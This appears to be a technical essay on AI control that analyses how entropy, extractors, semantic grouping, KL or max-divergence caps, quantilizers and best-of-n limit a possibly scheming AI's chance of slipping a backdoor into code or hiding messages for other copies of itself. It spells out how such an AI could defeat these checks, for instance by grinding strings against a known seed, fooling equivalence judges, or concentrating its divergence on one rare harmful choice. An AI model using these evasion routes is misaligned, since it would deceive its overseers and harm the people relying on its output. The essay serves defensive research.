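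The statistical complaint is stronger. An engineer can put a confidence interval around the frequency of the most common value, but as Johnston says, this ignores what the other values could reveal about the source. Collision entropy is a possible compromise, since it belongs to Rényi's family and is enough for the leftover hash lemma. Averages are also more reliable when a source produces many independent samples. Shaltiel explains that min-entropy describes the worst case for a single sample, while Shannon entropy describes what many samples contain on average. But a key usually comes from one sample, and a single guess can break it.

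### Sources that depend on the seed

The guarantees for seeded extractors all assume that the source is independent of the seed, and they fail without that assumption. Someone who knows the seed can generate random strings, hash each one, and submit the first whose hash begins with ten zeros, which takes about 1,000 attempts. The submitted string is still a uniform draw from about one in 1,024 of all strings, so its min-entropy is only about 10 bits below the maximum, but ten bits of the extractor's output are now constant. Dodis, Ristenpart and Vadhan explain in a 2012 paper that an adversary with t times the extractor's computing time can fix roughly log2 t bits of the output.

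One defence is to use an extractor that does more computation than the source can. In 2000 Luca Trevisan and Salil Vadhan proved that extractors can work without an independent seed on any source that a program of limited size can produce, but the extractor needs more computation than that program. *Multiplicative and Additive Extractors for Low Entropy Samplable Sources Under Reduced Assumptions* (2026) improves such constructions, relying on the unproven assumption that some problems solvable in exponential time need exponentially large circuits, even if the circuits are given lucky guesses. An overseer would need a lot of computation to use this defence against a large AI model, since the extractor would have to do more than the model does.

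Dodis and colleagues suggest accepting an output that is not quite uniform. They use a condenser, a function whose output has a small entropy deficiency, and build it from a collision-resistant hash function, for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. If the condensed outputs repeated often, anyone could easily find such a pair by running the source twice, so a source with limited computing power can't make them repeat often.

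For an adversary who can compute 2^40 hashes, the known attack removes about 40 bits of min-entropy. The proof guarantees only that the loss is at most about 80 bits, because 2^40 hashes find a collision with probability around 2^80/2^m. A 256-bit output would then keep at least roughly 176 bits of min-entropy, which is plenty for many keys. If the deficiency is β bits, an event with probability p under a uniform draw has probability at most 2^β · p under the condenser's output.

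Condensing can work even without a seed. Doron, Moshkovitz, Oh and Zuckerman showed this for sources made of many blocks, each with some min-entropy left once the earlier blocks are known, and *Improved Condensers for Chor-Goldreich Sources* (2024) builds on their work. Without a seed, no extractor can produce even one nearly fair bit from all such sources. *Seedless Condensers for Efficiently Samplable Sources* (Freitag, Silbak and Wichs, 2025) removes the seed for every source that an efficient program can produce. The construction assumes a strong form of collision resistance, and the paper shows that the usual kind of proof cannot derive such condensers from any standard assumption. It also covers sources in which one contributor picks half of the input uniformly at random and an adversary sees that half before choosing the rest. An overseer could be the first contributor and an AI the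 second.

A seed that many programs share raises a milder problem. Dodis, Vaikuntanathan and Wichs (2020), in *Extracting Randomness from Extractor-Dependent Sources*, consider an operating system that keeps one seed for a long time. The extracted bits affect how programs behave, the programs' behaviour affects the timing of later events, and those timings become the extractor's next input. The source then depends on the seed, but only through earlier outputs.

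A pseudorandom function is a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. In this setting, such a function makes a good extractor if it is secure enough. The result requires a source with limited computing power, and it can fail if the source also leaks information related to its input. It also assumes that the source never tries the extractor on the string it submits. This is reasonable for keystrokes and disk timings, but an AI that wanted a particular output would try the extractor on its string before submitting it.

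### An AI as the source

An AI that knows the seed is therefore a dangerous source of randomness, even if its output has high min-entropy. The simplest protection is to make the AI commit to its string before the overseer draws a fresh seed, so that the string cannot depend on the seed and the leftover hash lemma applies.

A bigger difference is that an answer has to be useful. A key only has to be unpredictable, so it doesn't matter what the hash does to the input. But hashing a program leaves 64 random-looking bits that no computer can run in the program's place.

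The overseer could use extracted bits to pick an answer instead. Suppose an AI writes 1,024 candidate programs, one of which has a backdoor, and ten extracted bits decide which one to use. If the bits are within ε of uniform, the backdoored program is chosen with probability at most 1/1,024 + ε. But the overseer hardly needs the AI's randomness for this, since an ordinary computer can supply ten good random bits. The overseer still lacks a trustworthy list of candidates, because the AI could put the same backdoor in all 1,024 programs and vary only the names and comments.

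If the ten bits do come from the AI, even a condenser may give no protection. An AI that knows the seed can try about 1,000 strings until one selects the backdoored program. Here p is 1/1,024 and β is 10, so the condenser's guaranteed limit, 2^β · p, is 1. The deficiency matters this much because there are few candidates. For a 256-bit key, the same deficiency would only raise the probability of a correct guess from 2^−256 to 2^−246.

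Extraction also makes up for a large entropy deficiency. A 10,000-bit recording of noise with only 128 bits of min-entropy is enough to produce a 64-bit key, because hashing concentrates the randomness. An AI's answers go through no such step, since its programs are used as written. If a task has 2^10,000 acceptable programs, an AI whose choice has 128 bits of min-entropy could still pick only from a tiny subset of them.

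The impossibility result for single functions shows that even a much higher min-entropy may not be enough. Whether a program contains a certain kind of flaw is a yes-or-no function of the program. If half of the acceptable programs contain the flaw, an AI can choose uniformly among those and always produce a flawed program, even though its choice has a min-entropy of 9,999 bits out of a possible 10,000.

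## When the harm can be done by many different outputs

A backdoor rarely depends on one exact text. The version of the mount file that uses a shell is vulnerable whatever the AI names its variables, and a programmer could create the same vulnerability in other ways. An overseer therefore needs to limit the probability that the AI chooses an answer from the harmful set B, which contains all the acceptable answers that would do the harm. If B makes up a share b of the N acceptable answers, it contains bN of them, and a uniform choice lands in it with probability b.

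Min-entropy gives the same limit as it did for condensers. With a deficiency of d bits, no answer has a probability above 2^d/N, so for the bN answers in B

P(B) ≤ 2^d · b

Each extra bit of deficiency can at most double the probability of harm. An AI reaches the limit if it chooses every answer in B with 2^d times the probability it would have under uniform choice. The overseer doesn't have to know which answers are in B, because the limit holds for every set that contains the same share of the possible answers.

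For Shannon entropy, the coin-flip argument about a single backdoored answer carries over, except that the coin now decides whether the answer comes from B. The flip contributes at most 1 bit. A choice inside B has an entropy of at most log2(bN), which is log2(1/b) bits less than log2 N, and a choice outside B has at most log2 N. Weighting the two choices by their probabilities gives

H ≤ 1 + log2 N − P(B) · log2(1/b)

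If d now stands for the Shannon deficiency, log2 N − H, this becomes

P(B) ≤ (d + 1) / log2(1/b)

Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, prove a more general version, which also covers baselines other than uniform choice.

Suppose a task leaves 100 bits of free choice and about one acceptable program in a million is harmful, so that N = 2^100 and b = 2^−20. A min-entropy deficiency of 10 bits limits the probability of harm to 2^−10, or about 0.001, while a Shannon deficiency of 10 bits limits it only to 11/20, or 0.55.

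An AI can get very close to that second limit. It could put half of its probability evenly on the 2^80 harmful programs and the other half evenly on the rest. Its Shannon entropy would be 1 bit for the choice between the two groups, 40 for the harmful programs and 50 for the rest, or 91 bits in total. The AI would therefore do harm half the time with a Shannon entropy only 9 bits below the maximum of 100. Each harmful program has a probability of 2^−81, so the min-entropy deficiency is 19 bits, and the AI would exceed a 10-bit limit on that deficiency.

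The two limits also respond differently when harmful answers become rarer. The table keeps the deficiency at 10 bits.

| Harmful share b | Limit from min-entropy | Limit from Shannon entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 2^−20 (one in a million) | 0.001 | 0.55 |
| 2^−30 (one in a billion) | 0.000001 | 0.37 |
| 2^−40 (one in a trillion) | 0.000000001 | 0.28 |

If an overseer adds checks that remove all but one in a thousand harmful answers, the min-entropy limit falls by a factor of 1,000. The Shannon limit changes little because it depends on the logarithm of b.

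The Shannon formula is loose when d is small. Even at a deficiency of zero, it allows a probability of 1/20 in the example, although a uniform choice does harm only once in a million. Gerchinovitz and colleagues give a second bound that is tighter there, and the overseer can also solve the coin-flip equation exactly. By the exact solution, holding P(B) to 0.001 requires a Shannon deficiency below about 0.008 bits, whereas a min-entropy deficiency of 10 bits is enough.

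### Imperfect keys and harm scores

Cryptographers use the min-entropy bound to decide how imperfect a key may be. In *Overcoming Weak Expectations*, Dodis and Yu (2012) consider schemes in which an attacker wins by producing a forgery. Some keys make forgery easier than others, and designers usually calculate the attacker's average chance of success over uniformly random keys. Dodis and Yu show that if a real key has a min-entropy deficiency of d bits, this average grows by a factor of at most 2^d. The keys that let the attacker win correspond to the harmful set.

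One example is a scheme for authenticating messages with a 256-bit key. The sender computes a tag by multiplying the message by the first half of the key and adding the second half, using arithmetic in which every result has 128 bits. An attacker who has seen one message with its tag can forge another with probability 2^−128 if the key is uniformly random. If the key has only 236 bits of min-entropy, the probability is at most 2^−108. Earlier researchers proved this with a separate calculation for imperfect keys, which the general bound makes unnecessary.

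The proof works for any harm score that is never negative, so harm doesn't have to be all or nothing. If the min-entropy deficiency is d bits, the average harm is at most 2^d times the average under uniform choice. Suppose one acceptable program in a million would cost a company $1 billion and the others would cost nothing. A uniform choice then costs $1,000 on average, and a min-entropy deficiency of 3 bits can raise this to at most $8,000. With a Shannon deficiency of 3 bits, an AI could choose a costly program about 18.5% of the time, for an average cost of $185 million. The Shannon bound also extends to partial harm, but only for scores with a known maximum, because an AI can make a rare, enormous loss more likely with little effect on the Shannon deficiency, which is an average.

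Dodis and Yu prove another bound for collision entropy. If the collision entropy falls d bits short of log2 N, the probability of harm is at most √(2^d · b). In the example, a 10-bit shortfall gives a bound of about 0.03, compared with 0.001 for min-entropy and 0.55 for Shannon entropy. Skórski's follow-up, *Optimal Overcoming Weak Expectations* (2017), shows that a smoothed form of collision entropy, which ignores events of small total probability, is essentially the weakest requirement that still protects the applications this bound covers.

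The 2^d bound fails if scores can be negative. Dodis and Yu illustrate this with the one-time pad, which encrypts a message by combining each bit with a random key bit. If the first key bit is always 0, the key has a deficiency of only 1 bit, but the first bit of the message is left unencrypted. They score an attacker's guess about the message as +½ if correct and −½ if wrong, so random guessing averages zero. The attacker averages zero against a perfect key and ½ against this one, but the bound would allow at most twice zero, which is still zero.

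A hidden bias can work the same way. Suppose half of the acceptable purchasing reports favour supplier X and the other half favour supplier Y. A uniform choice favours neither on average, but an AI that always favours X needs a min-entropy deficiency of only 1 bit. The overseer could count every report that favours X as harmful, which makes b equal to 1/2. The bound is then 2 × 1/2 = 1, so it doesn't limit how often the AI favours X. To keep X's share of the reports below 51%, the deficiency would have to be below 0.03 bits.

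### Choosing the deficiency

A min-entropy floor of 20 bits was enough against a single backdoored answer, but a fixed floor can give no protection when many answers are harmful. In the example, an AI that chooses uniformly among the 2^80 harmful programs has 80 bits of min-entropy, four times that floor, and 80 bits of Shannon entropy, yet it does harm every time.

A min-entropy floor of 90 bits would work for this task, because it amounts to a deficiency of 10 bits. But the same floor would fail for a larger task with 2^200 acceptable programs, of which one in a million is again harmful. About 2^180 programs would then be harmful, so an AI that always does harm could have 180 bits of min-entropy. A rule for tasks of different sizes therefore has to limit the deficiency.

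The allowed deficiency follows from the risk the overseer will tolerate. If the probability of harm may be at most t, the min-entropy deficiency may be at most

d = log2(t/b)

If 10^−9 of the possible answers are harmful and the tolerated probability of a harmful answer is 10^−6, the AI may make harmful answers a thousand times more likely than a uniform choice would. This limits the min-entropy deficiency to about 10 bits. The equivalent limit on the Shannon deficiency is about 0.0000085 bits.

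Underestimating b quickly makes this allowance too large. If the true share is 10^−7 instead of 10^−9, a deficiency of 10 bits can allow harm with a probability of about 10^−4, a hundred times the tolerance. The correct allowance would have been 3.3 bits. The allowance falls to zero at a share of 10^−6, and above that even a uniform choice exceeds the tolerance.

The overseer then has to lower b with better checks, and models that didn't write the answer may help. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol each secured about a quarter of the tasks that Wu and colleagues set, but their successes overlapped on only 62 tasks. The other four models secured 36 tasks on which both leaders failed. About 44% of the tasks were secured by at least one of the six models. Wu and colleagues suggest having a second model review the first one's work, although a model that avoids a flaw in its own code may still miss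 it in code it didn't write.

### One backdoor in many wordings

The 2^80 harmful programs can all contain the same backdoor. Suppose the acceptable programs have 2^20 different behaviours, one of which is a backdoor, and an AI can implement each behaviour in 2^80 ways by varying names, comments and spacing. Then N is 2^100 and b is 2^−20, as before. An AI that chooses uniformly within B always writes the same backdoor, so its program's behaviour has zero entropy and all 80 bits of entropy in the text come from names, comments and spacing.

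This is why entropy over tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time, may offer no protection. If a rule required an AI's text to have a particular hash, the AI could also satisfy it by rewording one program until the hash matched.

A limit on the deficiency does catch this AI, because extra wordings increase N and the size of B by the same factor and leave b unchanged. But it also rejects harmless AIs. An AI that chooses uniformly among the 2^20 behaviours and always writes in the same style delivers the backdoor only once in a million tasks, yet its text has 20 bits of min-entropy, which is 80 bits short of the maximum. Programmers and language models both have habits of style, so a rule about exact texts would often reject an AI because of its style.

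Choosing uniformly among texts also favours behaviours with more wordings. If the backdoored program is longer and has 2^90 wordings, while each of the others has 2^80, the AI would deliver the backdoor about once in a thousand tasks, rather than the once in a million it would if it chose uniformly among behaviours.

Measuring entropy over groups avoids these problems. The overseer groups texts that do the same thing and adds up their probabilities. The same bound then applies, with the number of groups in place of N and the harmful share of the groups in place of b. The AI that always writes the backdoor has a group deficiency of 20 bits, the largest possible, while the AI with a fixed style has a group deficiency of zero.

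### Removing the choice of wording

Grouping protects against harmful behaviour but not against hidden messages. An AI that chooses behaviours uniformly could still use its variable names to send up to 80 bits to another copy of itself. To stop that, the overseer has to remove the AI's choice of wording from the text that leaves the system.

*Unexploitable search* credits the idea of controlling entropy through a game to David Dalrymple, who has described a sequence of ways to do this. Dalrymple's research agenda, Safeguarded AI, would require an AI to supply a proof that its output meets a specification.

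The easiest case is a task with exactly one solution. If the AI also proves that its answer is unique, it can't hide anything in its choice of answer.

In the next case, solutions differ only in ways that don't matter, such as the order of items in a list. The overseer can convert each answer to a normal form, a standard version shared by all equivalent answers. Sorting does this for lists. For programs, a tool could delete comments, standardize the spacing and rename variables in order of appearance.

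When a normal form is too hard to compute, Dalrymple suggests keeping the solution inside a closed system that only answers queries, such as a request for the next action. Users would have to prove that each query gives the same result for all equivalent solutions.

Most practical tasks have solutions that behave differently from one another. For these tasks, Dalrymple would prove an upper limit on the number of behavioural groups that meet the specification. This also limits how much hidden information an answer in normal form can carry. Dalrymple has suggested that two bits a day might be acceptable, which would mean a choice among four groups each day. When the number of groups is too large for such a limit, Dalrymple's fallback is to make the AI choose at random.

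Having only a few groups of outputs limits the messages an AI can send much more effectively than the harm it can do. If one of four behaviours is a backdoor, the AI can choose it every day. The overseer therefore still needs to limit the deficiency, but even a uniform choice would do harm a quarter of the time, because b is 1/4.

### Grouping programs by what they do

Two programs are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) notes that no general method can decide this for every pair of programs. The paper's method instead runs the programs on a set of test inputs and groups those that give the same output as each other on every test input.

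These inputs have to differ from the tests that define an acceptable answer. All the versions of the mount file passed those tests, so grouping them by their test results would put the safe and unsafe ones together, and the entropy would be zero whatever the AI wrote. An input containing a semicolon would separate them, but the overseer would have to suspect that kind of flaw already to choose it.

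The entropy figure is misleading when a group mixes safe and harmful programs. If every group contains at least one harmful program, an AI can choose groups uniformly and still deliver a harmful program each time. To be safe, the overseer has to count any group that contains a harmful program as entirely harmful, which raises b.

Under a fixed floor, splitting one behaviour into several groups can make an AI that always writes the same backdoor look unpredictable. Splitting is less dangerous under a deficiency rule, as long as the overseer calculates b from those same groups.

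In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether code was correct without running it. They tested five models on 1,711 problems in Python, Java and SQL. For each problem they collected 11 answers, grouped those judged equivalent and calculated the Shannon entropy of the groups. A tool designed for ordinary language put most programs into a single group because it couldn't distinguish code that behaved differently. Bouchard and colleagues then asked a language model whether two programs would produce the same outputs for all valid inputs. When it answered yes, running the programs confirmed the answer in 93% to 97% of cases. Methods based on these judgments predicted correctness best in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and language.

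An error rate of 3% to 7% may be tolerable for finding accidental bugs, but an AI trying to hide a backdoor would look for the programs that the judge wrongly calls equivalent to safe ones.

### Semantic entropy

Researchers group answers in ordinary language by meaning. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023 to help detect when a language model is making something up. The method samples several answers to the same question, puts two answers in one group if each implies the other, and calculates the Shannon entropy of the groups. "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" go in one group, and an answer naming Madrid goes in another.

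Variety of wording is a poor substitute for semantic entropy. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) compared semantic entropy with measures of variety in words and phrases on three datasets. How strongly they were related differed between datasets, which the paper attributes to the measures capturing different kinds of diversity.

Semantic entropy is still an average, so it can stay high while one harmful meaning is likely. Researchers can replace the average while still grouping outputs by meaning in the same way. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) uses a measure from Rényi's family.

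The result also depends on who or what sorts the answers into groups. A natural language inference (NLI) model usually runs the implication test by predicting whether one sentence follows from another. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) tested such models on 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length. The average similarity score was only 0.29, although both answers in each pair stated the same fact. A general-purpose tool for comparing sentences made the opposite error, giving an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs that contradicted each other on the key fact, because the rest of the wording was nearly identical.

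These errors would help an AI appear random. It could state one harmful idea briefly in some answers and at length in others, and an NLI model might count them as different meanings. In *Position*, Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) warn that splitting one belief into several groups inflates the uncertainty score. They add that the score depends on settings such as the similarity threshold and the number of samples, which nobody can check against a true value.

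Hoche and colleagues trained a better tool for comparing the meanings of answers. They sampled many answers from a language model and had a second model mark each one right or wrong. Two right answers to the same question should mean the same thing, and a right answer should differ in meaning from a wrong one, so these marks supply training examples without anyone comparing meanings by hand. The new tool improved existing methods in 120 of 126 tests. The best combination had a 76% chance of rating a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one, compared with 68% for the best earlier method and 50% for guessing.

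Other comparisons also show that the groups are imperfect. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), automatic groupings agreed with a human rater on roughly four out of five pairs of answers. *Anchor and Check* (2026) audited 200 pairs that an NLI model had grouped and found that 8% clearly didn't belong together.

A judge's verdicts may not form consistent groups. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that semantic entropy assumes that if A means the same as B and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C. A judge that looks at one pair at a time can break this rule by matching A with B and B with C, but not A with C. Bouchard and colleagues' procedure compares each new answer with the first member of each existing group. If B comes first, all three answers go into one group and the entropy is zero. If A comes first, C gets its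 own group and the entropy is 0.92 bits.

More samples don't always make up for a poor judge. In *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) study answers with three possible meanings and a judge that compares every pair. The judge's error rates are known but depend on which meanings it is comparing. For some patterns of error, two distributions with different entropies produce almost the same verdicts. No method can reliably recover the entropy in these cases if the verdicts depend too weakly on the meanings. The threshold for how strongly they must depend scales as n^(−5/8) for n answers, which is about 0.013 for 1,000 answers. Most judges of everyday questions should be far above this threshold, but one comparing safe code with subtly flawed code might not be.

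Even grouping answers perfectly by meaning shows only how varied they are. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applied semantic entropy to TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. The method rated a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one 58% of the time, because models often repeat misconceptions with confidence. Steering is just as hard to detect from low entropy, because an AI that gives the same meaning every time may be pushing a hidden purpose, or the question may have only one acceptable answer.

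## Measuring distance from a trusted model instead of from uniform choice

A uniform choice among acceptable answers is often a poor standard for an AI. The mount file only has to pass 12 tests, so any passing version is still acceptable after someone adds lines that do nothing. Each added line multiplies the number of possible versions. Cluttered versions therefore vastly outnumber clear ones, and a uniform choice would almost always produce a cluttered version.

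Harmful answers may also be common under uniform choice but rare in the output of an older, weaker model that the overseer trusts. The overseer can then use that model's output distribution as the baseline and limit how far the AI departs from it. This also removes the need to count the acceptable answers, because the overseer can compute the probability a language model gives any text by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens.

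Trusting a model here means believing that it doesn't choose its answers to serve a hidden purpose. Its answers may still have accidental flaws, like those that Wu and colleagues found, and an AI that stays close to the trusted model will share many of them. But the trusted model should rarely produce a specific backdoor that someone planned in advance, and the overseer needs that rarity.

### KL divergence and max-divergence

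Write P(y) for the probability that the AI gives answer y, and Q(y) for the probability that the trusted model gives it. The ratio P(y)/Q(y) is how many times likelier the answer has become. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the average of the logarithm of this ratio over the AI's own answers, and max-divergence is its largest value:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log2(P(y)/Q(y))

D_max(P‖Q) = the largest value of log2(P(y)/Q(y)) for any y the AI can give

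Suppose an AI gives four answers with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the trusted model gives the same answers with probabilities 1/8, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The ratios of the AI's probabilities to the trusted model's are 4, 1/2, 1/2 and 1, and their base-2 logarithms are 2, −1, −1 and 0. The max-divergence is the largest logarithm, 2 bits. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithms weighted by the AI's probabilities, which is 1 − 0.25 − 0.125 + 0, or 0.625 bits. If the AI ever gives an answer that the trusted model never gives, both distances are infinite.

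Entropy deficiencies are the special case where Q is uniform. Q(y) is then 1/N, and the log ratio equals log2 N minus the surprise of y. Its average is log2 N − H, the Shannon deficiency, and its largest value is log2 N − H_min, the min-entropy deficiency.

The limits on a harmful set B therefore carry over, with Q(B) in place of the share b. For a max-divergence of d bits,

P(B) ≤ 2^d · Q(B)

If instead the KL divergence is d bits, the limit is (d + 1)/log2(1/Q(B)).

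Suppose human programmers use a shell for the mount command 1% of the time, and the baseline imitates them. An AI limited to a max-divergence of 1 bit from the baseline can use the shell at most 2% of the time, while a limit of 1 bit of KL divergence allows about 28%.

### Quantilizers

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group, proposed the quantilizer, which caps the ratio directly. It ranks the possible actions by score and picks at random from the top share q of the baseline. With q = 0.1, each action in the best-scoring tenth becomes ten times as likely as under the baseline and all the others become impossible, so the max-divergence is log2 10, or 3.3 bits. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the resulting guarantee that a 0.1-quantilizer's expected loss is at most ten times the baseline's.

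The largest ratio is the right quantity to cap when the overseer knows only that the baseline's average harm is small. If a strategy makes one action 1,000 times as likely, all of the harm might come from that action, and the expected harm would then be 1,000 times higher. Taylor proved that no strategy can guarantee to multiply expected harm by less than its own largest ratio. Among strategies that keep the ratio at or below 1/q, the quantilizer scores highest because it puts as much probability as the cap allows on the best actions.

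This guarantee assumes that the hidden part of the score can only be a loss, or at least that its gains are limited. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines the cases where hidden gains are unlimited. If hidden losses are also unlimited, the baseline's average can look harmless because the two cancel out, and a quantilizer might select only the losing actions. Only pure imitation of the baseline then has any guarantee. If losses are limited, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or plain optimisation.

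Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but the score measured how far it leaned. To build the quantilizers, Carey collected human demonstrations and trained networks to imitate the top-scoring ones. Agents trained only to maximise the flawed score exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed them. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat pure imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. One of those was a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. However, the guarantee covers an exact quantilizer, and a network trained on a few hundred games only approximates one.

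A quantilizer's safety also depends on the baseline, as MIRI points out. Quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where ten decisions by a 0.1-quantilizer can make a particular sequence of actions 10^10 times as likely as under the baseline.

### Best-of-n sampling

Developers often use a simpler method: they draw n answers from a model and keep the one with the highest score. An answer y can be kept only if it is among the n draws, which has probability at most n · Q(y). The max-divergence is therefore at most log2 n, which is 4 bits for n = 16.

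The KL divergence is smaller. Give each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, according to the share of the baseline that scores worse, and assume there are no ties. The best of n draws has rank u with density n · u^(n−1), whereas a single draw has density 1, so the log ratio is log2 n + (n − 1) · log2 u. Averaged over the winning answers, this comes to

KL = log2 n − (n − 1)/n · 1.44

For n = 16 that is about 2.65 bits. The table shows why this figure alone would be a poor safety limit. It compares the worst case under three kinds of policy, or ways of choosing answers, for an event with a baseline probability of 2^−20, about one in a million.

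| Policy | KL divergence (bits) | Max-divergence (bits) | Probability of the event, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 16 draws | 2.65 | 4 | 0.00002 |
| Quantilizer with q = 1/16 | 4 | 4 | 0.00002 |
| Any policy with the same KL as best-of-16 | 2.65 | 17.4 in the worst case | 0.165 |

The last policy produces the event about one time in six and otherwise imitates the baseline. It has the same KL divergence from the baseline as best-of-16, but it can make the event more than 10,000 times as likely. A quantilizer's two distances are equal because the ratio of its probability to the baseline's is the same for every answer it gives.

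The cap for best-of-n holds no matter what score is used to pick the winner. For example, an overseer could have a trusted model write 16 programs and let an untrusted AI choose one. If the trusted model writes a certain backdoor once in a million programs, the untrusted AI can choose a program with that backdoor at most 16 times in a million.

### KL penalties in training

Most developers who limit a model's distance from a baseline during training use KL divergence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. They reduce the score by a penalty proportional to the language model's KL divergence from the original model, because the reward model is less reliable on answers unlike those it was trained on.

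*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail completely. The paper treats the reward as an answer's true value plus an error. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the baseline, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, then for any target M and any ε above zero, some policy has an average reward above M and a KL divergence from the baseline below ε. When the heavy tail comes from the error and the true value has a light tail, such a policy is worth no more than the baseline, however high its reward.

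The proof uses a version of the coin-flip plan, in which the policy imitates the baseline almost all the time but with a small probability gives an answer with a very high reward. The policy raises the total probability of answers with a reward above t to c/t, which adds roughly c or more to the average reward. Its KL divergence from the baseline is at most about c/t times the log of one over the baseline probability of such rewards. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows.

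For instance, suppose the baseline's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1. The average reward is then 1.5. Rewards above a million have a probability of 10^−18, and a policy that raises that probability to 10^−4 has an average reward of about 150. Its KL divergence from the baseline is only 0.0045 bits, but its max-divergence is 46.5 bits. If the max-divergence were capped at 10 bits, the best policy would average about 15.

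The same argument applies when the reward is an AI's secret reward S rather than a mistake in training, if a few rare answers have enormously high values of S. The AI could then score much higher on S while its average distance from the baseline stays close to zero.

The penalty works better with light tails. Kwa and colleagues show that a small KL divergence then allows only a small change in average reward. If the error is also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, loosening the penalty makes the true value grow without limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and they doubt that it holds in practice. They give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of true value, yet selecting for high reward ends with a true value of zero.

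They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Rewards for 16,000 answers written by a Llama model looked approximately normal, and so light-tailed, and a search for extreme inputs found little to exploit. Producing the best of these inputs 1% of the time would add about 19 bits of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This is reassuring about those models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs. The theorem shows only that bad policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues say the training process determines whether a model reaches one. A developer can rule out this failure by capping the reward, though that may distort tasks such as trading, where rare large losses matter.

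A ratio cap doesn't make a heavy-tailed reward useful. Kwa and colleagues also studied a quantilizer, an agent that picks at random among answers whose reward exceeds a threshold. If the errors are independent and have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, then at a very high threshold almost every answer is selected because of its error, and the average true value falls back to the baseline's. The cap still limits how much more likely any harm becomes.

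In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study agents that maximise a fixed, imperfect measure of outcomes. They give conditions under which random or simple behaviour is safe but a sufficiently capable agent tends to cause a catastrophe, unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about human preferences. In their model, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. Quantilizers rest on a similar idea, since a larger q means weaker optimisation.

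### Staying close to human imitation

In the comments on Pfau and Irving's post, Greenblatt proposed addressing the exploitable search problem with a KL penalty that uses a human as the baseline. During training, the overseer stops the AI partway through some of its outputs and asks a person to continue from there as effectively and safely as possible. A second model learns to imitate these continuations, and the AI is penalized for its KL divergence from that model. Greenblatt argued that steering often requires choices that would look very strange coming from a person, so penalizing strange choices directly discourages harm. Greenblatt thought the original pretrained model would be a worse baseline because it might be scheming, or else be much less capable than a person.

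A defender of the post first replied that a KL penalty on tokens has the same weakness as an entropy bonus, since both measure the text instead of what it does. After reading Greenblatt's proposal more closely, the defender accepted that it was different but raised two other concerns. First, a penalty for departing from human behaviour holds the AI back once it could do better than a person. Second, people would have to keep writing continuations throughout training. The post is about AI systems doing AI research at or beyond human level, where its authors don't want to assume such help is available. The defender added that the proposal might turn out to be preferable if capable people could be hired cheaply.

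The exchange also did not settle how quickly each method would train away a bad starting habit, such as importing an insecure package in the first few lines. Greenblatt's method has an advantage here, because a person who takes over partway can repair the program, and the imitation model can learn to do the same. However, KL divergence allows an AI that almost always writes like a person to incur its whole penalty on one rare choice. A ratio cap would prevent this and would also work with Greenblatt's baseline, but it would make the capability problem worse.

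### Near access-freeness

Copyright law gave researchers a reason to compare the two distances. A company may want assurance that its model won't reproduce a song or a program from its training data. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) compare the model with a "safe" model that never had access to the work in question. They call a model k-near access-free if, for every protected work, its divergence from the corresponding safe model is at most k bits.

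The distance from the safe model can be measured with either max-divergence or KL divergence. If the max-divergence is at most k bits, the probability of any event is at most 2^k times its probability under the safe model. A safe model that was not trained on a long text will almost never produce it, so copying remains extremely unlikely even with a moderate k.

With KL divergence, they need an extra assumption, which is that the log ratio rarely strays far from its average. If it is within a fraction ε of the average except with probability δ, then

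P(E) ≤ 2^((1+ε)k) · safe(E) + δ

for any event E. A policy that follows the coin-flip plan violates this assumption. In the earlier example with a KL divergence of 2.65 bits, the log ratio is 17.4 bits for the harmful event and −0.26 bits for everything else, and it is never close to 2.65. To cover both values with δ = 0, ε has to be about 5.6, and the bound then returns the true probability of 0.165. KL divergence works as a safety limit here only if something else rules out rare, large departures.

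Training a separate safe model for every protected work would be too expensive, so Vyas and colleagues train only two. They split the training data so that each protected work is in only one half, and train one model on each half. For max-divergence, they combine the models by giving each text the smaller of its two probabilities and rescaling so that the total is 1. Suppose each model recites a different memorised text half the time, and the two otherwise behave identically. The smaller probability is zero for both memorised texts, so the combined model never recites either. Every other text becomes twice as likely as it was under each model, which gives a max-divergence of 1 bit.

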